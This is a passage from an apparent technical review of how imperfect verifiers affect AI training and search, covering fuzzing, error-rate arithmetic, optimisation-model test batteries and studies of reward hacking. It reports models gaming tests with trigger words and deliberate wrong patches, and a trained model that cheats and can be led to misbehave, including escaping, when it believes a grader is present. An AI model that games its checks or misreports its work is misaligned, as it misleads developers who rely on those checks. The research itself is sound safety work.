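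Removing stray spaces and full stops before the comparison should recover many correct answers at little risk, though Xin did not measure a repaired version. The tolerance is harder to fix, because requiring whole numbers to match exactly would stop the false acceptances but also reject rounded answers where the task allows them. The percentages do not estimate how often these checkers misjudge real models' answers, because models add stray punctuation or line breaks less often than Xin's rewrites do.

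### Faults that survive screening

Even extensive human screening can miss faults. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came from the software projects' developers, failed before the fix and passed after it, and then went through the screening by 93 developers described earlier. A year later, the tests for 26 tasks, or 5.2% of the set, still accepted wrong patches. Xin cites a 2026 measurement by Rajan of 28.5%. The higher figure may reflect a more thorough search for wrong patches that pass, and does not mean that the tests got worse.

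Published benchmarks also reject correct work. Abrich cites a study in which Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled 150 FAIL verdicts from five benchmarks for agents that operate computers, including WorkArena, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The study did not examine PASS verdicts, and Abrich's audit of WorkArena concentrated on false acceptances, so neither gives a full error rate for WorkArena.

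Developers can add tests to catch more wrong patches, but a suite that rejects correct patches will keep doing so until someone removes or loosens the test responsible. To find that test, developers need correct solutions that differ from the reference, just as they do to find the unnecessary conditions in GPT-6 Astra's verifiers.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing a verifier produces far more verdicts than a person can check, so a second, stricter verifier helps pick out the suspicious ones. The full procedure has five steps.

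1. Choose a set of tasks with known answers.
2. Write a program that generates many variants of good and bad responses, and label each from how the program made it.
3. Run the permissive and strict verifiers on every response.
4. Inspect the responses on which they disagree, and decide which verdict is right.
5. Add a check for each confirmed fault, then measure again on variants that played no part in the repair.

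Jaideep Ray tried this in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* with verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls, which are requests from a model to another program, here written in JSON. Ray wrote a strict version and a deliberately faulty version of each verifier. The faulty arithmetic verifier, for example, accepted the first number anywhere in the response, and the faulty code verifier accepted a program that merely printed the expected text.

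Over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted an average of 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray then added the strict checks one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the results for tool calls.

| Checks in the verifier | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
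| Plus the right tool name | 374 |
| Plus the right values | 187 |
| Plus no extra fields | 124 |
| Plus no repeated fields | 62 |
| Plus nothing outside the JSON object | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors, but the size of each drop depends on how many wrong calls of each kind the fuzzer generated and on the order in which the checks were added. For arithmetic, requiring the response to mark its final answer cut false acceptances from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers, added next, removed none. It might have removed many if it had been added first, so this result is not a reason to leave it out.

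The strict verifiers' perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ray both planted the faults and wrote the checks that block them. The tests of existing software are more informative. On 60 wrong and 40 correct arithmetic responses, math-verify accepted all 40 correct ones and ten of the wrong ones. Those ten gave the right value in a sentence but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether that counts as wrong depends on the format the task requires. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy rejected all 60 wrong responses and accepted all 40 correct ones. However, it could not read 24 of the 100 responses, compared with ten for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats not included in this test.

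A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. So this result isn't evidence that jsonschema can tell right calls from wrong ones.

The main tests of tool calls and programs contained no correct responses, so a verifier that always returned FAIL would have matched the strict versions on them. In a separate set of 20 programs, the strict code verifier accepted all four correct programs and rejected all 16 wrong ones, but four correct programs are too few to establish a low false-rejection rate.

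Comparing two verifiers reveals only the faults they do not share. In the sorting example, the original verifier and the version repaired to check the output's length and total disagree on eight of the original's nine false acceptances. Both accept the ninth list, [2,2,2], so comparing them would miss that error.

The stricter verdict can also be wrong. Xin found that the two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten correct answers they both judged, and in each disagreement one setting had rejected a correct answer. A developer who always sided with the stricter verdict would make the verifier worse. Step 4, which takes the most human work, therefore needs an independent decision about the candidate.

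### States nobody listed

Testers can plant more realistic faults by taking them from a verifier's own history. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight checks for the programs that score agent benchmarks. To validate the checks, the researchers planted 21 variants of seven kinds of defect in the scoring of three sets of tasks, for 63 combinations. They copied one kind of defect from an earlier version of the scoring function, which changed the data it was supposed to score and did not restore them. The 63 combinations are not independent, because two of the three sets of tasks share scoring code.

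A verifier can also miss a fault because it examines the wrong evidence. In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) studies changes that remove a server's protection against future quantum computers. Servers and their clients agree on an encryption key at the start of each connection, and newer key-agreement methods are designed to resist attacks by these computers. If someone removes the newer method, the server still starts, passes its tests and accepts connections, so no ordinary failure reveals the change.

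Han took six changes that caused the loss and compared three ways of detecting it. Reading the settings file caught two, and reading the settings that the software reported as in force caught four. Only making a real connection caught all six, because the protection depends on what the client supports as well as the server.

The connection test can also miss faults. Some clients support one of the newer methods and some support another. A test client that supports only the first method cannot detect that the server has dropped the second. A client that supports both also misses the fault, because it switches to whichever method remains and reports a protected connection. A tester therefore needs more than one kind of client. Han tried to measure how often such a check would reject a harmless change in real projects, but the study did not reach the minimum sample it had set in advance, so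 how often it does so is unknown.

Han also ran three studies of AI agents that edited such settings, and used a program to check whether each edit had removed the protection. To test the program, two annotators who had not seen its verdicts labelled 216 cases, which covered every kind of decision it had reached in two of the studies. A third person settled their three disagreements, and the program's verdicts matched all the final labels. But one of the three kinds of violation occurred only four times, too few for a firm result. Han drew up the list of cases before the third study was complete, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the program handles any new kind of case that arose there.

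## What happens when a model is trained or searches against an imperfect verifier?

The audits described so far ran a verifier on a fixed set of candidates and counted its mistakes. A model that is searching for a PASS, or being trained to get one, keeps producing new candidates and may need only one false acceptance. An error rate measured on fixed inputs therefore understates the risk.

Let ε be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. If a solver makes N wrong attempts and the verdicts are independent, the verifier rejects all of them with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance that at least one passes is

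1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If ε is 1%, a hundred wrong attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false acceptance.

| False-acceptance rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row is realistic, because a verifier that has rejected 60 known-bad inputs in a row may still have a false-acceptance rate as high as 4.9%. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of a false acceptance in a hundred wrong attempts needs a rate of about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes some 5,800 rejections in a row.

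The formula also shows a weakness in DeepSeek's filter, which kept a task if the model passed it at least once in a hundred attempts. If a task has no correct solution and its verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, the task has a 63% chance of being kept, and any reward it gives in training will be for a wrong attempt.

When a solver retries until something passes, the quality of the result depends on how often the solver is right, as it does for filtered training data. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and suppose the verifier accepts every right answer. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

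(1 − p)ε / [(1 − p)ε + p].

With ε at 1%, the share of passing answers that are wrong is 1% if the solver is right half the time, 8% if it is right one time in ten, and 91% if it is right one time in a thousand. Allowing more attempts makes a PASS more likely but does not change these shares. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues that reached the same conclusion: false acceptances limit the accuracy of this kind of search, however much computation it uses. The limit is lowest on hard tasks, which developers are also most likely to retry.

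### Attempts that are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic verifier gives the same result each time it checks the same candidate, so a solver gains nothing by resubmitting a rejected answer. A solver that avoids repeats does better than the formula predicts. For example, the repaired sorting verifier, which checks order, length and total, accepts one of the 26 wrong lists. A solver that picks a list at random 26 times, with replacement, has a 64% chance of finding it, while a solver that tries each list once will always find it.

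Feedback can help a solver much more. Suppose a wrong candidate passes only if three details each have the value the verifier accepts, and each detail has ten possible values. A random candidate has a one in a thousand chance of passing. If the verifier reports which details failed, the solver can keep the ones that match and try new values for the others, so it needs at most ten attempts.

A model may also reason about the verifier before its first attempt. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, and reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards. Such a model's wrong attempts will tend to fall where it expects the verifier to be weak, so a sample of ordinary mistakes does not represent them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends fuzzing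 before training starts because, in its planted-fault experiments, search and simple reinforcement learning both exploited verifier faults to earn high rewards for wrong answers.

### Attacking a test suite

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested how often a model could deliberately get wrong patches past the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 tried this on 49 tasks and succeeded on nine (18.4%) with one attempt each. After two more rounds, in which the model also received the logs of its failures, the total rose to 14 tasks, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. The audit cost $6.04 in model fees.

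If each round had the same 18.4% chance of success on every task, three independent rounds would have succeeded on about 46% of tasks. The actual total was lower, probably because some suites had an obvious gap while others had none that this model could find. The search formula applies to one verifier at a time, and using an average rate in it overstates how many verifiers will fail. Rajan did not run three rounds without the logs, so some of the rise from nine to 14 tasks may come from the extra attempts alone.

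Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one of the patches passed the project's tests. This would include a patch that the model meant to be wrong but that actually fixed the bug. The sample is small, so if three of the 14 tasks were miscounted this way, the rate would fall to 22.4%. The figure may also be too low, because Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models and a stronger attacker might find gaps in more of the test suites. On R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training, the attack succeeded on four of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result, with one attempt per task.

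Weak tests may also raise pass rates without any deliberate cheating. Rajan compared 134 published sets of results on SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models passed the 14 hackable tasks more often than the other 35, by 14.1 percentage points. The published 95% interval is narrow (11.8 to 16.5 points), but all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, and the 14 hackable ones come from only two software projects. Those tasks could be easier for some reason the difficulty ratings missed, and more submissions would not reveal it.

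Rajan then had a model write new tests for 11 of the tasks to block the wrong patches. A language model read the new tests and judged that they repaired 10 of the tasks. Rajan ran eight of the tests it had approved. One worked as intended, six failed on the correct patch, and the test framework could not run the eighth. One of the six required a function that encodes special characters to decode them instead.

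The remedy was to require each new test to pass on a known-good input, the correct patch, before the judge considered it. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Discarding those 65 left three tasks repaired, and letting the model try again raised the number to nine. Without this check, most of the new tests would have replaced a false acceptance with a false rejection. The nine repairs are provisional because the judge read the code, without running it, to decide whether each surviving test would catch the wrong patch.

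### Random errors and the factor J

Training differs from search because each verdict slightly changes the model. The effect of the verifier's errors depends on their type. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the candidate is right or wrong. An exploitable error is a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger.

Random errors have a simple effect. Let a be the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong answer earns a. The difference between them is

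J = 1 − a − b.

In the training method described at the start, each answer's reward counts relative to the average of its group. If a fraction p of the group's answers are right, the expected average is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp. A right answer's expected reward is therefore J(1 − p) above the average, and a wrong answer's is Jp below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 1 − p and p. Random errors multiply both by J, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly.

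For example, if a is 20% and b is 10%, J is 0.7. A verifier that accepts or rejects at random has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, right answers get less reward on average than wrong ones, and training makes the model worse.

The method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which adds another factor. Suppose one answer in ten is right. With a perfect verifier and a large group, a right answer gets a weight of 3.0. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, the average weight of a right answer falls to about 2.7. If it instead accepts 20% of wrong answers, the weight falls to about 1.6, although J is 0.8 in both cases. False acceptances lower the weight more here because most answers are wrong, so accepting a fifth of the wrong ones nearly triples the number of passes.

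Experimental results are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code. With J fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 when the verifier made no errors.

J gives the direction of learning under random errors, but it does not reliably predict how well a particular model will perform after training. In another study from the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Their Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was higher, at 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in training runs of fixed length,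 with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J is calculated from two fixed error rates, but when an error is exploitable, these rates change as the model learns. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain that word. The false-acceptance rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. If training leads the model to use the word in every answer, the same verifier accepts everything and J falls to 0.

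*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums of three to six decimal numbers. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time to a perfect verifier and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new questions after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

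| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers written in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
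| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo had not caught up by the end of training. Rejecting a common notation did almost no lasting damage, because the models learned to write their answers another way. False acceptances tied to a trigger did far more harm, and the "python" trigger left both models much worse than before training.

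The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. Training strengthened that habit, which made the model's arithmetic worse.

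Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage. They give each answer the weight it would get from a perfect verifier, then average the weights of the answers that contain the trigger. The result is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger. The four triggers below illustrate the pattern.

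| Trigger | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

When the trigger was "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model stopped using it before it could do harm. Triggers that were associated with good answers spread even if they were rare at first, and left accuracy stuck well below where it would have been with a perfect verifier.

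These results suggest that a verifier's error rate is a poor basis for approving it. In one comparison, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one so that it accepted only those on one side. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but produced worse models, probably because it rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low. The effect of a fault also depends on the solver. A model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

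False rejections were less harmful, even at an extreme rate. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, nearly all right answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a model can only get around false rejections if some right answers pass. If a verifier fails every answer in some part of the subject, the model gets no reward to learn from there.

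Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some of the training steps. Doing this on one step in ten undid most of the damage from the triggers that had only halted progress. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning. This method could help developers who have a perfect verifier but lack the resources to run it at every step, though those who rely on machine-written verifiers often don't have a perfect one.

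The arithmetic task is much simpler than real work, and the researchers planted the faults themselves, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. The pattern was the same with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes cases in which models found faults that nobody had planted. In one, a language-model verifier tended to approve answers with a certain kind of opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became that opening. In another, also with a language-model verifier, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the verifier accepted. The survey finds that language-model verifiers lean towards accepting. A program with a fixed rule can be exploited too. In a study of logic puzzles, the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right, and models learned to list labels instead of working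 out the rule behind them.

### Weak tests that did little harm

A verifier can also accept many wrong answers without measurable harm to the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained two groups of five copies of a small coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One group earned rewards by passing the original tests, and the other by passing the additional tests from MBPP's extended version.

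The copies trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other group. They did only 0.20 points worse when both groups were scored with the additional tests on tasks neither had trained on. The 95% upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin the study had set in advance as acceptable. Both groups did better than the untrained model, so the gap was not small because both had failed to learn.

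The extra reward was therefore mostly a measurement error, and some of it went to code that wasn't wrong. The study examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Others failed because of defective additional tests, invalid inputs or time limits, which is another instance of the labelling problem.

There were still more than 1,300 genuinely wrong programs, but the model did not learn to produce more of them. Their variety is a likely reason. On the task with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different. Missing test cases also have no feature in common across tasks, so no single word or habit would have earned a reward everywhere. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the affected tasks, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.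 When right and wrong programs in the same group passed, they earned equal rewards, so training did not favour the wrong ones over the right ones.

The result held in two other model families, and the number of rewarded mistakes did not grow in a planned extension to 800 steps. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A larger model trained for longer might find flaws in the tests that these models did not. Training on the original tests may also have hurt performance on new tasks whose original tests were weak. The first model did 1.6 points worse on those tasks after this training, but five tasks accounted for most of the difference, and the other families did not clearly show it.

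A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce the most false acceptances. The study drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and recorded what share failed the additional tests. Tasks with a high share also produced most of the false acceptances during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the training tasks flagged as weak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false acceptances. However, samples from the untrained model can only reveal mistakes that it already makes.

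### Verifiers that weaken as solvers improve

A verifier's measured error rate may also go out of date as the solver improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, whose 2026 study Gupta and Joshi cite, used a language model to judge answers without a reference solution. The judge rejected 68% of a weak solver's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger solver's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the judge had accepted every right answer, J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17, and the learning signal would have shrunk by three quarters.

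The judge also rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of the problems, against 0.6% on the easiest. A developer who tests a verifier on easy problems or with an old model's mistakes would miss both effects. The study compared different solvers but did not train one, so it shows how errors vary with the solver, not how they change during training. Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that run tests or compare an answer with a key. A sorting program's wrong output, for instance, is no harder to check when a better model wrote the program.

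### Effects beyond the training tasks

False acceptances can also affect later training when a verifier filters the examples used to teach another model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models a task whose tests they could pass without solving the problem, and examined what happened when a few such solutions got into the training examples. Contamination of about 1% was enough for some models to learn to exploit the tests, and the behavior returned when they later trained by reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six models that received contaminated examples went on to exploit the tests heavily, as did two of the eight that received none. The two contaminated models' true performance collapsed, while the other two only stopped improving. A verifier that filters training examples can therefore do harm even with an error rate that would seem negligible in a benchmark.

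Developers also worry that a model rewarded for cheating on tasks will behave badly elsewhere. Rajan cites a November 2025 report in which Anthropic linked rewards for wrong solutions in its own coding environments to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage. A later Anthropic study, published by Qi and colleagues in August 2026 and described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found narrower effects. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It then cheated readily on graded tasks, including in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face a month earlier.

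Outside graded tasks, the model behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But Qi and colleagues could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment. Training against faulty verifiers had apparently taught it to put passing above everything else whenever it believed a verifier was present.

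This second-hand account gives examples without rates, so it does not show how reliably the bad behaviour stays within graded tasks. The blog suggests, with cautious optimism, that the damage from faulty rewards may stay confined to situations that resemble training. That would protect ordinary users more than developers who use an agent for graded work, since many programming jobs include a score or a test suite. It would also make the model harder to evaluate, because an evaluation that looks like a graded task may bring out behaviour that other uses do not, and one that hides the grader may miss it.

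## What can testing find when nobody has the right answer?

Egashira and colleagues could track their models' true accuracy because a program can check sums exactly. Many tasks have no such reference. In a 1982 article on "non-testable" programs, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people write some programs to find an answer they don't know, so they have nothing to compare the output with. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. It finds that researchers have made much more progress on generating test inputs than on judging the outputs.

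Even when nobody can say whether a machine-written verifier should accept a candidate, testing can find a few faults, such as crashes, that are wrong whatever the right verdict was. The tester can find others by comparing programs that different authors wrote for the same task, or by checking whether one program's outputs are consistent with each other when its input changes.

### Comparing independent programs

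Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently from the same specification. In differential testing, the tester gives both programs the same inputs and investigates any difference in their outputs. If only one output can be correct, a difference proves that at least one program is wrong, even if nobody knows the right output. The earlier comparison of permissive and strict verifiers is an example of differential testing.

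Some differences are harmless. For example, two correct programs may round decimals differently. In the launch interceptor experiments described earlier, every author received the same function for comparing decimals, which removed one source of such differences.

Agreement between programs is weaker evidence, because of the shared mistakes described earlier. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that two or more of the human-written programs in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. The blog made the same calculation for each programming language in Ron and colleagues' repeat of the experiment. For Rust, two or more of the AI-written programs failed together on 424 inputs, compared with about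 six expected. Choosing programs that look different may not help, because variety in the code does not show whether the programs fail independently, as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out.

An optimisation model describes a decision mathematically, with a quantity to minimise or maximise and a set of constraints. Language models often write both the mathematics and the code that solves it, and the two can agree but still give the wrong answer. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the mathematics and the code allowed the same decisions and ranked them in the same order, across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model. They matched in 43.2% of outputs, but only 25.2% of outputs both matched and gave the correct answer, so about four in ten matching pairs had a wrong answer.

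The ORSMT software can also rebuild the code from the mathematics, or the mathematics from the code. This raised the share of outputs in which the two matched to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of outputs both matched and were correct. Comparing the mathematics with the code doesn't reveal a requirement that both omit.

### Relations between outputs

A tester with only one program can run it on related inputs and check the outputs against each other. If a program computes eˣ, its outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, up to rounding, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. Barr and colleagues use this as an example of a metamorphic relation, which must hold between a correct program's outputs when its input changes in a known way. Such relations need not be numerical. For example, a search for pages that match either of two queries must return at least as many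 results as a search for one of them.

A relation of this kind exposes the faulty sorting verifier, which checks only for ascending order. The tester gives it the output [1,2,3] twice, first with the input [3,1,2] and then with the input [3,1,5]. One list cannot be the sorted version of both inputs, so a correct verifier accepts it at most once. The faulty verifier accepts it both times, so the tester finds the fault without labelling either candidate correct or incorrect.

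A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. One that computes 2ˣ passes the test for eˣ, and so does one that returns 1 for every input. If the relation itself is wrong, correct programs will fail. People usually work out relations by hand, and Barr and colleagues call automating this the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. A tool called Daikon records a program's runs and proposes properties that none of them violate. In a study by Staats and colleagues, cited in the survey, people misclassified half of the incorrect properties Daikon proposed.

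### A battery of tests for optimisation models

Optimisation is unusual because mathematicians have already proved many relations of this kind. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, turned them into a set of tests they call a battery. The tests check optimisation models written by a language model, just as the tests in earlier sections checked verifiers. Below, "formulation" means the optimisation model, to distinguish it from the language model that wrote it.

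Li and Hai call each number in the problem's text a slot, and the text gives each slot a role. For example, 200 is a capacity in "at most 200" and a requirement in "at least 200". Other slots are rates (such as the load a truck carries per trip), costs, rewards, or ratios (shares of a total). A formulation is faithful to these roles if it uses each number only where it fits its role.

Suppose a firm must deliver at least 100 crates on a budget of $300 and wants to minimise emissions. A truck trip carries 10 crates, costs $20 and emits 6 kg. An electric van trip also carries 10 crates, but it costs $40 and emits 2 kg. If *t* and *v* are the numbers of truck and van trips, a faithful formulation is:

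minimise 6t + 2v

subject to 10t + 10v ≥ 100, 20t + 40v ≤ 300, and t, v ≥ 0.

The best plan is five trips of each kind, which uses the whole budget and emits 40 kg. The 100 is a requirement and the 300 is a capacity. The emissions of 6 and 2 act as costs because the firm is minimising them, while the dollar prices are the rates at which trips use up the budget. The table shows how this formulation responds to the six main families of tests.

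| Test | Change | Response of the faithful formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise the budget from $300 to $600 | Emissions fall from 40 kg to 20 kg |
| Curvature | Try budgets of $200, $300 and $400 | 60 kg, 40 kg and 20 kg |
| Zero resource | Cut the budget to $0 | No plan is possible |
| Prohibitive cost | Raise the van's emissions to a million kg | 60 kg, the same as with no vans |
| Zero requirements | Require no crates | 0 kg |
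| Exchange | Swap all the truck's numbers with the van's | 40 kg, as before |

The direction test works because every plan that fits a $300 budget also fits a larger one, so raising the budget can't make the best plan worse. Suppose the language model reverses the budget constraint and writes 20t + 40v ≥ 300. The formulation still runs, and its best plan is ten van trips, which cost $400 and emit 20 kg. When the tester raises the budget to $600, the plan must cost at least $600, so the best plan becomes 15 van trips, which emit 30 kg. The larger budget has made the best plan worse, which proves that the formulation is faulty. Raising the budget only to $360 would not have shown this, because the original ten-trip plan already costs more than that.

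The curvature test checks for diminishing returns. A firm that uses the best $200 plan half the time and the best $400 plan the other half spends $300 on average, and its average emissions are halfway between those of the two plans. The best $300 plan can't be worse than this mixture. The test allows fractions of a trip because mixing plans may require them.

Setting a resource to zero shows whether a formulation has left out the constraint on that resource. Without the budget constraint, the example would still produce a plan with ten van trips when the budget is zero. Li and Hai run this test only where a trusted formulation shows that no plan should be possible.

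In the prohibitive-cost test, the tester raises the van's emissions until the best plan stops using vans. The result must then equal that of the best plan with *v* fixed at zero, which is ten truck trips and 60 kg. Li and Hai prove that the two results become exactly equal beyond some finite figure, which here is 6 kg per van trip, where the van loses its advantage over the truck. A formulation that omitted the van's emissions and minimised 6t alone would give 30 kg however high the tester set them. The reverse test, which removes the reward for an activity in a maximisation problem, is not reliable because a correct plan may still include that activity to make a rewarded one possible.

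If the firm has no crates to deliver, it should emit nothing. A formulation that maximised emissions by mistake would give a plan that sends 15 trucks and emits 90 kg. Finally, the exchange test swaps all the van's numbers with the truck's. This only changes which vehicle has which name, so the best value must stay the same.

Other tests check facts that are true of every formulation. For example, deleting a constraint can't make the best value worse. These tests can catch software that misreports the solver's results, but they can't detect a wrong formulation, because the facts are true of it too.

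### Why a tuned threshold gives false alarms

Li and Hai call a test sound if every faithful formulation passes it. A failure then proves that the formulation is unfaithful, just as a failed test refutes a verifier. In the terms used for verifiers, such a test is complete but not necessarily sound, because it may also pass unfaithful formulations. Even a test that passes every formulation meets Li and Hai's definition.

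ReLoop, an earlier tool by Lian and colleagues, uses a threshold test. It cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its size and raises an alarm if the best value changes by less than 5%, assuming that the formulation left out the constraint. But the best value of a correct formulation may also stay the same if the resource was never scarce. Li and Hai give the example of a bakery chain that must choose which of three depots to operate. The cheapest plan costs $2,760 a week and leaves the Aston depot closed. Cutting Aston's capacity doesn't change that cost, so the threshold test flags the correct formulation, which the battery passes.

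Adjusting the threshold can't solve this. With any threshold above zero, a correct formulation can have a capacity so large that a thousandth of it is still enough. The best value then doesn't change, and the test raises a false alarm. A threshold of zero removes the false alarms, but then the test never flags anything.

The battery's software can't raise a cost to infinity, so it tries two very large values and checks whether the results are converging. In a constructed example, it used values of a million and a billion and rejected correct formulations, because exact equality required a cost above about five billion. Larger test values corrected the error. The theorem's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and it holds for the software only if the test values suit the data.

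### What the battery cannot detect

Li and Hai also prove that the battery misses some errors. If a formulation doubles both emissions figures, every value it reports doubles. All the tests still pass, because they only compare these values with each other or with zero, or check whether a plan exists. Li and Hai consider this harmless because the best plan is still five trips of each kind, but a firm that used the formulation to calculate its emissions would report 80 kg instead of 40 kg.

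The battery also misses any extra constraint that never affects a plan during the tests. Suppose the language model wrongly adds a limit of 20 truck trips. With a budget of $300, no plan can include more than 15, and raising the budget alone makes the firm use more vans. The tests in the table therefore can't reveal the limit. If the firm later has to deliver 400 crates on $800, the right plan is 40 truck trips, but the formulation will allow no plan. A tester would have to raise the requirement and the budget together to find this fault.

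A single number that is wrong by a constant factor is also hard to detect. Suppose the formulation multiplies the van's emissions by ten, perhaps through a mistake with units. It recommends ten truck trips and 60 kg. Any test that changes one number at a time still gives a reasonable result, because higher van emissions still count against using the van. The exchange test can expose the error because swapping the two vehicles' numbers applies the factor of ten to the truck's 6 kg instead of the van's 2 kg. The best value then jumps from 60 to 310, when it should stay the same. The test needs a second activity with the same kinds of numbers, and many problems don't have one.

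### How much it detected

Li and Hai started with 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT, a collection of word problems with human-written formulations. From these they made 6,947 faulty versions, each with a single error of one of eleven kinds. They also ran their own version of ReLoop's threshold test. The table gives the share flagged for eight of the eleven kinds of error. The battery could use the human-written formulation to decide which tests to run in the first column of results, but not in the second.

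| Formulations | Battery, with human-written formulation | Battery, without it | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Minimise and maximise confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
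| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
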